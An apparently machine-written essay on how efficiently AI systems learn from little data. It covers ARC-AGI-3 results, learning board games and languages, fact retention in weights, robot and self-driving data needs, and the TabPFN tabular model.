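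In the spring of 2026, models were mostly failing ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported at its launch that every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models to find out why. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that to copy the picture in the corner, it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout because there seemed to be bricks at the top and a paddle below. Its prior knowledge misled it, much as the princess misled the people in Dubey and colleagues' experiment.

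Scores then rose very quickly.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
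| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports the score for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the score for Opus 5 and says the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the scores the foundation released on 4 December.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra avoided the failures of the spring. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. The result was a symbolic world model, built from a few dozen or a few hundred observations rather than millions of frames. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure probably comes from the setup that preserves reasoning, or covers only levels that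 Astra finished, since a model that beat people on 96% of all levels would score far more than 62.7%.

### What a model keeps between moves

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves from one move to the next. The other setup, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

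OpenAI drew attention to the difference in July, after Opus 5 beat its model by a wide margin. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When its reasoning was kept and old material was summarised, the same model scored 38.3%, nearly five times its official score. Chollet replied that software built specially for the benchmark is not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if the company reports them and their cost.

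The setup that preserves reasoning seems fairer for a comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A person who had to rely on a page of notes before every move would also need more actions. The standard setup is still informative because it shows how much a model can pass on to itself in writing, which for Astra was much less than it had worked out.

Software built for the test can raise scores without making a model better at learning. The Decoder's launch report describes a hand-built setup that scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. By July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several programs that scored 99% to 100% on the public games. One of them, Retrodict, records every frame and lets the model act on a proposed rule only if the rule reproduces what has already happened. The method is sensible and probably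 useful elsewhere, but its designer could study all 25 public games in advance.

The foundation's competition is a stricter test because the games are private and ARC Prize allows no internet access during the evaluation, so entrants cannot use GPT or Claude. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts second place 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs and third place 11.86 points behind second. Models that anyone can download can evidently learn such games quickly.

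On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles, the best competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on its public leaderboard, which suggests that some of this ability doesn't depend on training on internet text.

### Whether the games were new to the models

A model may need few actions because it learns quickly or because it has practised on similar games. The foundation publishes 25 of its games, and developers can easily pay people to design hundreds more in the same style. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Annotators could have written out good reasoning, failed attempts and recoveries for comparable puzzles, and reinforcement learning could then have rewarded exploration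 and planning. This doesn't show that Anthropic trained on the test games themselves, and the company hasn't explained the improvement. The foundation had already warned in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that AI reasoning still depends on how well training has covered the relevant knowledge, and that this creates new ways for a test to be contaminated.

Guanghan Ning tested this suspicion with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, although it led Fable-class models by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle, built from common mechanics, before making its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on another puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

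A model that knows the rules before its first move has recognised the game rather than learned it by playing. In Chollet's formula, most of its performance would come from its priors. A person who had played thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer actions than a first-time player.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one poor result on an odd game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing badly overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole, but by much less. He expects the same progression as with programming tests, where models mastered the most popular ones first and then became good at programming in general.

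The evidence on Opus 5 therefore suggests that it both learns better and was better prepared, and that preparation probably accounts for much of its extra gain on ARC-AGI-3. This evidence can't show how much of Astra's much higher score also comes from preparation.

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't count reasoning. A model may write thousands of words or work through dozens of imagined moves between actions, but only the actions affect its score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Leaving out the reasoning is reasonable for a measure of sample efficiency, though Byrnes's objection to ignoring imagined practice applies here too.

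Extra reasoning also lowered the cost of running Astra. With the standard setup, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. At maximum effort it reasoned more about each move, but it needed so many fewer moves that the total cost fell by nearly half.

### Thirty plays of a board game

Learning to win a small puzzle game takes minutes, whereas learning a job takes weeks of practice at similar tasks. The published evidence on this slower kind of learning is much less favourable to models. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test based on Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which the player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is fairly obscure, involves little spatial reasoning and rewards both planning and careful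 tactics. The part used in the test takes a person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of plays.

Each model played either 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a map and a database of the cards, and Epoch AI encouraged it to take notes and learn from its mistakes. Only the last fifth of the plays counted, so a model with 30 plays could use the first 24 to experiment.

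GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve at all. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started higher. Two weaknesses help to explain this:

- The models took too much damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round in this way, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 and lasts about 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, enough for about 7.7 rounds.
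- They hardly experimented. Before each play, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. The main choices allow 32 broad types of deck, but during the plays set aside for learning, models used their favourite type at least half the time, and in some cases every time.

The second weakness is striking because avoiding it requires no skill at the game. A person told that 24 plays don't count would probably try several decks.

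There is little human data to compare with the models' results. The expert score of 20 objectives out of 21 comes from one experienced player's account of a recent game. Epoch AI guesses that most beginners would complete between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, with low scores more common, and thinks the models do better than many of them at first. It has not measured how fast beginners improve, so nobody can say how many times more plays a model would need than a person. People might also improve slowly at first, since shuffled cards make it hard to tell a good decision from good luck. The finding that the models' scores stayed flat does not depend on human data.

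Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI first called this modest, given that the guide was close to an answer key. It later wrote a better guide, with specific step-by-step instructions for scoring well, and reported a larger effect. So the models could use good lessons from somebody else, at least if the lessons were concrete, but they couldn't extract such lessons from their own play. Letting models run code and use the companies' own agent software made no significant difference.

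This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results. Epoch AI published its test on 1 July 2026, before Opus 5 and Astra came out. Two of the models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 0.43% and 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so they were poor at learning short games as well. Newer models may do much better at Earthborne Rangers, since they have the skill at turning observations into rules that the older ones lacked. But unlike ARC-AGI-3, the game also requires models to carry lessons through many long sessions, mostly in the form of notes.

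### A language from one grammar book

A new employee learns partly by reading, and a model can take in a whole manual at once. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how well models learn from such material in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They chose Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. A model received material from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a small set of translated sentences, and then had to translate new sentences.

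Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of letters it shared with a correct version. The best model of the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose prompt could fit the entire book, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

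This is impressive sample efficiency. Even a large grammar book holds only a few hundred thousand tokens, fewer than a child in a talkative household hears in a month. The comparison between the model and the person is also fairer than most, because both started with extensive knowledge of other languages.

However, the models seem to have learned less from the book than these scores suggest. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations of the grammar. Almost all the improvement came from the examples, and hardly any from the explanations, which make up most of what a linguist writes. A small translation model fine-tuned on the example sentences did about as well as a large model given the whole book. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani,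 which the models had already seen in training.

A grammatical description did help with tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was correct. But when translating, the models apparently found similar sentences and adapted them instead of applying the rules they were given. A person who reads that a verb changes when its subject is plural can use the rule in a sentence unlike any example.

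That difference would matter in a new job, where a manual may state a rule without illustrating it. In the first strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers, too, general advice helped less than explicit steps. But Aycock and colleagues used models from 2024, long before any model could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. A current model might make much better use of the explanations.

### How many times a model must see a fact

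All of this learning happens in the prompt. When developers train new information into the weights instead, they usually have to include it in the training many times.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much information networks store after repeated exposure to facts. They trained the networks on short biographies of invented people, so that no model could already know the answers. The biographies included details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. A network could store about 2 bits of this information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. A birthday, one of 365 days, holds about 8.5 bits, so it takes up roughly four parameters in the first case and nine in the second.

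These figures describe a network filled to capacity. A very large model with unused capacity may retain a particular fact after far fewer exposures. Junk text also affects retention. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text, networks stored about 20 times less of the useful information after the same 100 exposures. Labeling the useful text with a source name, such as a website's, largely reversed this loss because the networks learned which source had the useful information.

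Repetition alone is also not enough for a model to use what it has stored. In *Part 3.1* (2023), an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network on one biography for each of 100,000 people, repeated many times. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The network could recite the biographies, but it answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the facts in a different order, it answered about 97% correctly.

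A network trained on only one version of a person's biography may learn that the birthplace follows a certain string of words, rather than that it belongs to that person. Different versions share only the person and the facts, so the network has to connect the two. A fact that appears on only one web page is like a biography with only one version, which is probably part of why pretraining needs so much text.

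### Rewriting a small library

If variety is what a model lacks, a developer can manufacture it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and stories, about 1.3 million tokens in all. They wanted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about these texts from memory. Their method works as follows:

1. A larger model, GPT-4, lists the people, places and ideas in a text.
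2. For many pairs and groups of three from the list, it writes a new passage about how they are related in that text.
3. The smaller model continues its pretraining on these passages, mixed with some ordinary text so that it doesn't forget what it knew.

The passages came to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the originals. At 250 words a minute, a person could read the originals in 65 hours but would need more than two and a half years of nonstop reading to finish the passages.

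| What the model had to go on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Its original training | 39.5% |
| Further training on the texts themselves | 38.2% |
| Further training on simple paraphrases | 43.1% |
| Further training on the 455 million tokens | 56.2% |
| Its original training, with relevant passages in the prompt | 60.4% |

Training on the original texts didn't help. Training on the new passages helped a great deal, and each doubling of their number added a similar amount. But even 350 times as much rewritten text as original text gave only about 80% of the benefit of putting the right passages in the prompt. The improvement didn't come simply from what the larger model, GPT-4, already knew about these texts, since it answered only 51.3% of the questions correctly from memory.

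The method uses a very large number of training tokens but required only 265 human-written documents. People also go over new material in their heads, but they can remember how a short story ends without going through 350 versions of it.

### Why reading works better than training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of learning directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote sets of statements about things that don't exist, often with nonsense words, so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers. They gave a Gemini model the statements either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it questions that required a small inference, such as reversing a comparison or combining two facts.

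The model generally made these inferences more flexibly when the information was in its prompt than when it had been fine-tuned on the same information. The difference was very large on simple reversals. Suppose a model is given the invented fact that Marla Venn composed "Nine Rivers". With that sentence in its prompt, it can easily answer who composed "Nine Rivers". After fine-tuning on the sentence, it can often complete "Marla Venn composed" but may fail to answer who composed the piece.

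Large models show the same weakness with real facts learned in pretraining. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time. When asked to name the celebrity child of one of those parents, it was right only 33% of the time.

The difference comes from when the model processes the fact. If the fact is in the prompt, the model can use the question to find the relevant part of the sentence and combine it with other sentences, using patterns of inference learned from trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning happens before anyone has asked a question. It adjusts the parameters so that each word of the sentence becomes more likely after the words before it, which does not make "Marla Venn" more likely after "Nine Rivers". The adjustment also has to be small, because the same parameters store everything else the model has learned,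 and a large change for one sentence would damage the rest.

Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning handled some reversals well when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge. They also improved fine-tuning by having the model draw inferences from the statements in its prompt, which it is good at, and adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues' passages about pairs of characters probably work for a similar reason.

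### After the context ends

Because in-context learning ends with the context, a model that has read the Kalamang grammar can't translate Kalamang in its next conversation unless someone supplies the book again. Similarly, a model that has spent a week finding out which of a company's suppliers deliver late needs that information supplied again. Rereading the material takes compute in every later session, and a prompt can hold only a limited amount of it.

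Notes are the usual remedy, and they can work well, as they did for the Minecraft agents that shared theirs. But the note-taker has to decide what to write down before knowing what will be useful. Astra dropped from nearly 100% to 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, and the players of Earthborne Rangers took notes for up to 30 games without benefit. According to Faisal, the winning paper in the 2026 ARC Prize instead gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, which the model searches with code. This keeps the facts, but the model must find and reinterpret them each time.

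In-context learning is short-lived, which also weakens Patel's suggestion that thousands of copies of one model could pool their experience. What each copy learns in context stays with that copy unless developers pass on notes or train the experience into the weights, and training it in requires hundreds of versions of each fact.

For facts in documents, that need may be only an expense, since a model can rewrite a document overnight and computation gets cheaper every year. It is less clear what a model should rewrite when it has learned a skill it can't fully put into words, such as calming an angry customer. Reinforcement learning could train such a skill into the weights, but it would need a reliable way to check each attempt and many more attempts than the model made on the job.

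## Robots, cars and small scientific datasets

If general intelligence requires learning from little data, the requirement should be clearest in tasks for which no large datasets exist. Developers of robots, driverless cars and scientific models have all faced such shortages and have dealt with them differently.

### Why there is no internet of robot actions

People wrote web text for one another, and AI developers could copy it at almost no cost. A robot learns most directly from video of a task paired with the position of every motor from moment to moment. Nobody had a reason to make such recordings, and a person who washes the dishes leaves no record of how they did it. Developers usually collect this data through teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel while a computer records the camera video and joint positions.

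The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had spent most of a year producing. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as long as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years.

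Goldberg doubts that simulation or web video can fill the gap in robot data. Simulators work well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny changes of shape. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but working out the exact three-dimensional movement of fingers from a flat picture is very hard. He would rather use conventional engineering to get robots doing paid work, and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels.

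The 100,000 years measure duration, not how much a robot needs to learn. A robot that only cooks and cleans doesn't need the equivalent of all the law and chemistry in a chatbot's training text. But an hour of reading may teach more than an hour of folding towels, which would make the real gap larger. Goldberg's projection also assumes a constant pace of data collection, and that pace changed within months.

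### Recording people instead of robots

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The start-up was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and its next model, GEN-1, had over 500,000. Xiaomi (2026), Dyna Robotics (2026) and LiberAI (2026) followed with their own collections. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) gives the figures for GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented in November 2026.

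| Model | Announced | Hours of recordings | Years if played without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |
| DYNA-2 | August 2026 | over 1 million | 114 |
| Liber-0 | November 2026 | over 2.2 million | 251 |
| GR00T 2 | November 2026 | 436,000 | 50 |

At the pace Generalist reported in 2025, collecting Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. The largest collection in the table is only a quarter of one per cent of that amount.

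Companies grew these collections so quickly by recording people. Generalist says it trained the base models of GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data, using data from cheap devices that people wear while they work. Dyna Robotics used video from the wearer's point of view, and Xiaomi started with recordings from handheld grippers. GR00T 2's data included 402,730 hours from head-mounted cameras and only 23,500 hours from remotely controlled robots. That is less than three years of robot data, not far from the one year that Goldberg counted.

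Models also learn more per hour from some kinds of recording than from others. LiberAI trained one model on 10,000 hours of recordings from hand-tracking gloves and another on 2 million hours of web video of people, then gave both the same robot training. The glove model did better with 1/200 of the hours. LiberAI makes the gloves, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is consistent with Goldberg's doubts about web video. It also suggests that a developer can get around the problem by paying for better recordings.

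### Whether skill follows a scaling law

Generalist pretrained models on different fractions of its data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. The error in predicting the next movement fell steadily as the pretraining data grew, following a scaling law as it does for text. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

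Dyna Robotics ran a larger test of the same idea. It trained one model design on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of video of people, keeping the mix of sources the same. According to gmagazine, the error on video held out from training fell in proportion to D^−0.018, where D is the number of hours. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports each model's scores on 14 tasks after further training on robot data.

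| Hours of video | Error by the fitted law (1,000 hours = 100) | Score on 14 robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 96 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 92 | 45% |
| 1 million | 88 | 53% |

Ten times as much video lowers the error by only 4% but raises the score by 11 points on average. Much of the error is probably unavoidable, because two people rarely reach for a cup in the same way. A small reduction can therefore reflect a useful gain in skill. If each further tenfold increase also added 11 points, 100,000 years of video would bring the score to about 85%. That is a crude extrapolation from four results, but it suggests more video alone is a slow way to make robots reliable.

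An average score can change smoothly even when individual skills change suddenly. Dyna Robotics' robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of data, but it succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million hours. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier scores, which were all zero.

The benefit of more video also varies between robots. The 2026 survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes Nvidia's EgoScale project, in which task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000. The robot's hand had 22 movable joints and closely resembled a person's. The survey does not establish how much of the gain depended on that resemblance or how far the trend would continue.

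### How much data a new task takes

The large collections are useful mainly because they reduce the data needed to learn the next task. Generalist fine-tuned three models on about an hour of robot data for each of three tasks: folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported results from much less data, on ten shorter tasks such as unzipping a pouch or opening a jar. Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that its robot had not practised.

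| Model | New data for each task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-0's design with no pretraining | About 1 hour | 19% |
| GEN-0 | About 1 hour | 64% |
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour | 99% |
| GEN-1.5, in context | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% |
| GEN-1.5, fine-tuned | 5 minutes, or about 50 demonstrations | 83% |
| GR00T 2 | None | 40% |
| GR00T 2 | One demonstration | 71% |
| GR00T 2 | Five demonstrations, under 3 minutes in all | 95% |

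When a demonstration is placed in GEN-1.5's 30 seconds of memory, the robot attempts the task at once, much as a chatbot follows a worked example in its prompt. Generalist had not trained the model to do this. Fine-tuning worked better with more data. It changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model was mostly rearranging skills it already had. After learning to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot could also do it with a banana. When it had a dustpan instead, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

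These results seem to meet the requirement of learning from little data, at least if we count only the data for the new task, but they should be discounted somewhat. Infobae, citing TechRepublic, notes that Nvidia chose its 50 tasks from those on which GR00T 2 had already passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the 95% figure excludes tasks the robot couldn't learn. LiberAI used a harder selection of 60 tasks that GPT-6 proposed, and gave its robot no demonstrations of them. Liber-0 succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at picking things up and placing them, 34% at other kinds of handling, and 10.5% at the hardest tasks, which included long sequences of steps.

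All these figures also come from the makers' own tests. Robotics researchers often try each method 25 times or fewer, and a robot that succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts could have a true success rate from about 41% to 77%. Positronic, a company that sells software for running robot models, started a public test called PhAIL to provide firmer numbers. According to Nebius, one of its partners, the test measures the throughput and reliability of real robots moving goods from one bin to another, as warehouse pickers do.

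The comparison changes when all of a learner's experience is counted from the start. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, so GEN-1 had about four times as much experience and DYNA-2 about nine times. These ratios are much smaller than the 50,000 or more for text, but they compare learners with very different abilities. A five-year-old with 29,000 waking hours can find a toy in a messy room, open its box and improvise when the lid sticks, without anyone having collected demonstrations of the task. At equal skill the ratio would be much larger, though nobody can say how large until a robot reaches that level.

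Patel makes a fairer comparison in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. The operator uses the robot's cameras and motors, so poor hardware can't explain why the robot does less on its own. The operator has a lifetime of experience using hands, but GEN-1 and DYNA-2 were trained on more than a lifetime of video or other recordings of people using their hands.

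### What carries over from video and language

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested how little robot data is enough when a model has already watched a great deal of ordinary video. It uses LeCun's approach of predicting a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel, and it works in three stages:

1. A network learns from more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's movements, to predict summaries of the parts that training hides from it.
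2. A second network learns from less than 62 hours of robot recordings how a movement of the arm changes the summary.
3. The user supplies a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the first move of the best sequence, looks again and repeats.

The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The arms always reached the right position. They grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and they picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, an earlier robot model, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%. For picking up and placing, the system received pictures of intermediate stages as well as of the goal, which helps explain why it succeeded more often at this longer task than at grasping.

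A person had to provide those pictures, and the system was sensitive to camera position. It also took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. It had evidently learned a good deal from video about how objects move, but after training on 62 hours of robot data it was still unreliable, even at moving a cup.

Nvidia measured the contribution of human video more directly by varying how much of it went into GR00T 2's training, in an experiment on 72 tasks described in *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). The real robot scored 50% with none of the video and 70% with all of it. In simulation, the score rose from 64% to 77%. The human video was 12 times as long as all the other recordings combined, so 20 points is a useful but not dramatic gain. However, recording a person at work is much cheaper than having someone steer a robot through the same job, and a developer may care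 more about that saving than about the number of hours.

Language models can control robots better than many people expected. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 74.8% on a robotics test called RoboLab-120, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on another test, which used two-armed tasks. These results count against the premise that what a model learns from text does not transfer far enough. But Astra took 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, which is too slow to catch a slipping object.

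Nvidia therefore combined the two kinds of model. A reasoning model divided the job into steps and checked progress, while GR00T 2 carried out the movements. Together they assembled a toy aeroplane, a tractor and a car from scattered parts in 97% to 98% of attempts, compared with 71% to 84% for GR00T 2 alone. The combination still has weaknesses. GR00T 2 has no sense of touch and sometimes misses a half-turned screw, and a humanoid robot wiping up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded less than half the time.

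So far, robotics has relied mostly on more data. Companies recorded people, then transferred what models learned from the recordings to robots. Generalist also credits better algorithms for some of GEN-1's improvement, but it has not measured how much. Simulation may contribute more than Goldberg expected. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that researchers now use it to teach robots to align gears and connect cables, tasks close to the delicate contact that Goldberg thought simulators handled badly.

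### Learning to drive

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because their makers have had the money and time to collect huge amounts of data. Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

The ratio depends on which miles one counts. The table assumes 25 hours of lessons, an average speed of 25 miles an hour and 93,000 waking hours by age 16. Waymo itself published the figures for 2020 and for simulated driving.

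| Waymo's driving | Hours | Compared with the lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million road miles by January 2020 | 800,000 | 32,000 times | 9 times |
| 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 | 11 million | 430,000 times | 116 times |
| 20 billion simulated miles by 2021 | 800 million | 32 million times | 8,600 times |

Patel's range fits Waymo's simulated miles, or the billions of road miles that Tesla's customers have driven with its software, but not Waymo's own road miles. When Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, its cars had spent only about nine times as many hours on the road as a teenager has spent awake. The streets were wide and sunny, and Waymo had mapped them in detail and simulated billions of miles of driving. Still, most of Waymo's road miles came after its cars could already drive on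 their own.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But the article also reports that several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

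Byrnes sees the amount of data needed for driving as evidence of a missing algorithm, and the freeway incidents fit this view. A new driver who has never seen a line of patrol cars block a road would probably guess what the police want, because they know what police are for. A car's driving program must be trained on such scenes or generalize from others. According to Goldberg, Waymo relies on people who log in remotely when a car encounters something unfamiliar.

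Others blame the car's small computer. Some of Byrnes's critics estimate that a network able to learn driving from about two years of experience would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Speed is also a problem. Astra needs 18.56 seconds for one decision, and a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 250 metres in that time. The small version of GR00T 2 runs on a robot's own computer and takes 124 milliseconds, in which the car would travel less than two metres.

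This explains why companies put small networks in cars, and small networks need more data. But according to the scaling laws for text, increasing a network's size alone reduces the data it needs by a factor of only about ten. A company could also train a large network in a data centre and use it to teach a small one, which would avoid much of the problem. The onboard computer therefore probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

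The safety standard probably accounts for more. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network to steer from about 72 hours of recorded driving. By their measure, the car drove itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip near their office, excluding lane changes and turns. The measure counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 98% means a person took over about 12 times an hour. The network learned to stay in a lane from a few dozen hours of driving, which is roughly enough for a person too, but nobody could have sold such a car as a taxi.

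Rare accidents also take many miles to measure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a company to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, they would have to drive without a single death for

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is almost exactly as far as Waymo's cars have driven without anyone at the wheel. A learner has to pass a half-hour test with one examiner, and society accepts that new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Much of the mileage in the usual comparison serves as evidence that a car is safe rather than as practice it needed to drive.

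There is still a case for a missing algorithm, because no company has built a car that can handle strange events as well as a person after a comparable amount of experience. On ordinary streets, however, developers have made up for slow learning with more data, simulation and careful engineering, and their cars are now safer than most human drivers as measured by injury crashes.

### A model that learns from small tables

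Doctors, chemists and engineers often keep their data in tables with a few hundred rows. A medical table might list each patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and whether a treatment worked. Large collections of text or video help little in finding the pattern in such a table, and until recently most people trained a new model on each table.

TabPFN takes another approach. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in Nature in January 2025. They trained one network to read a complete table and fill in the missing answers:

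1. A program draws a random web of causes and effects, in which, for example, A influences B, while B and C together influence D.
2. It sends random numbers through the web and records the values at some points as the columns of a table. One column becomes the answer. The program also adds realistic faults, such as missing entries.
3. It hides the answer in some rows, and the network predicts it from the rest of the table. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.
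4. After about 130 million such tables, the parameters stay fixed. A doctor can then supply a real table as the prompt, and the network predicts the answer for a new patient in one pass.

In effect, the network has learned to weigh all the processes that could have produced the table:

prediction = sum over possible processes of (what the process predicts × how probable the table makes it)

Suppose only two processes could have produced the table. Given the table, the first is 80% probable and the second 20%. The new patient has a 90% chance of recovery under the first process and a 30% chance under the second, so the combined prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. Training on so many tables teaches TabPFN to give nearly the same answers as this calculation would, without listing the processes one by one.

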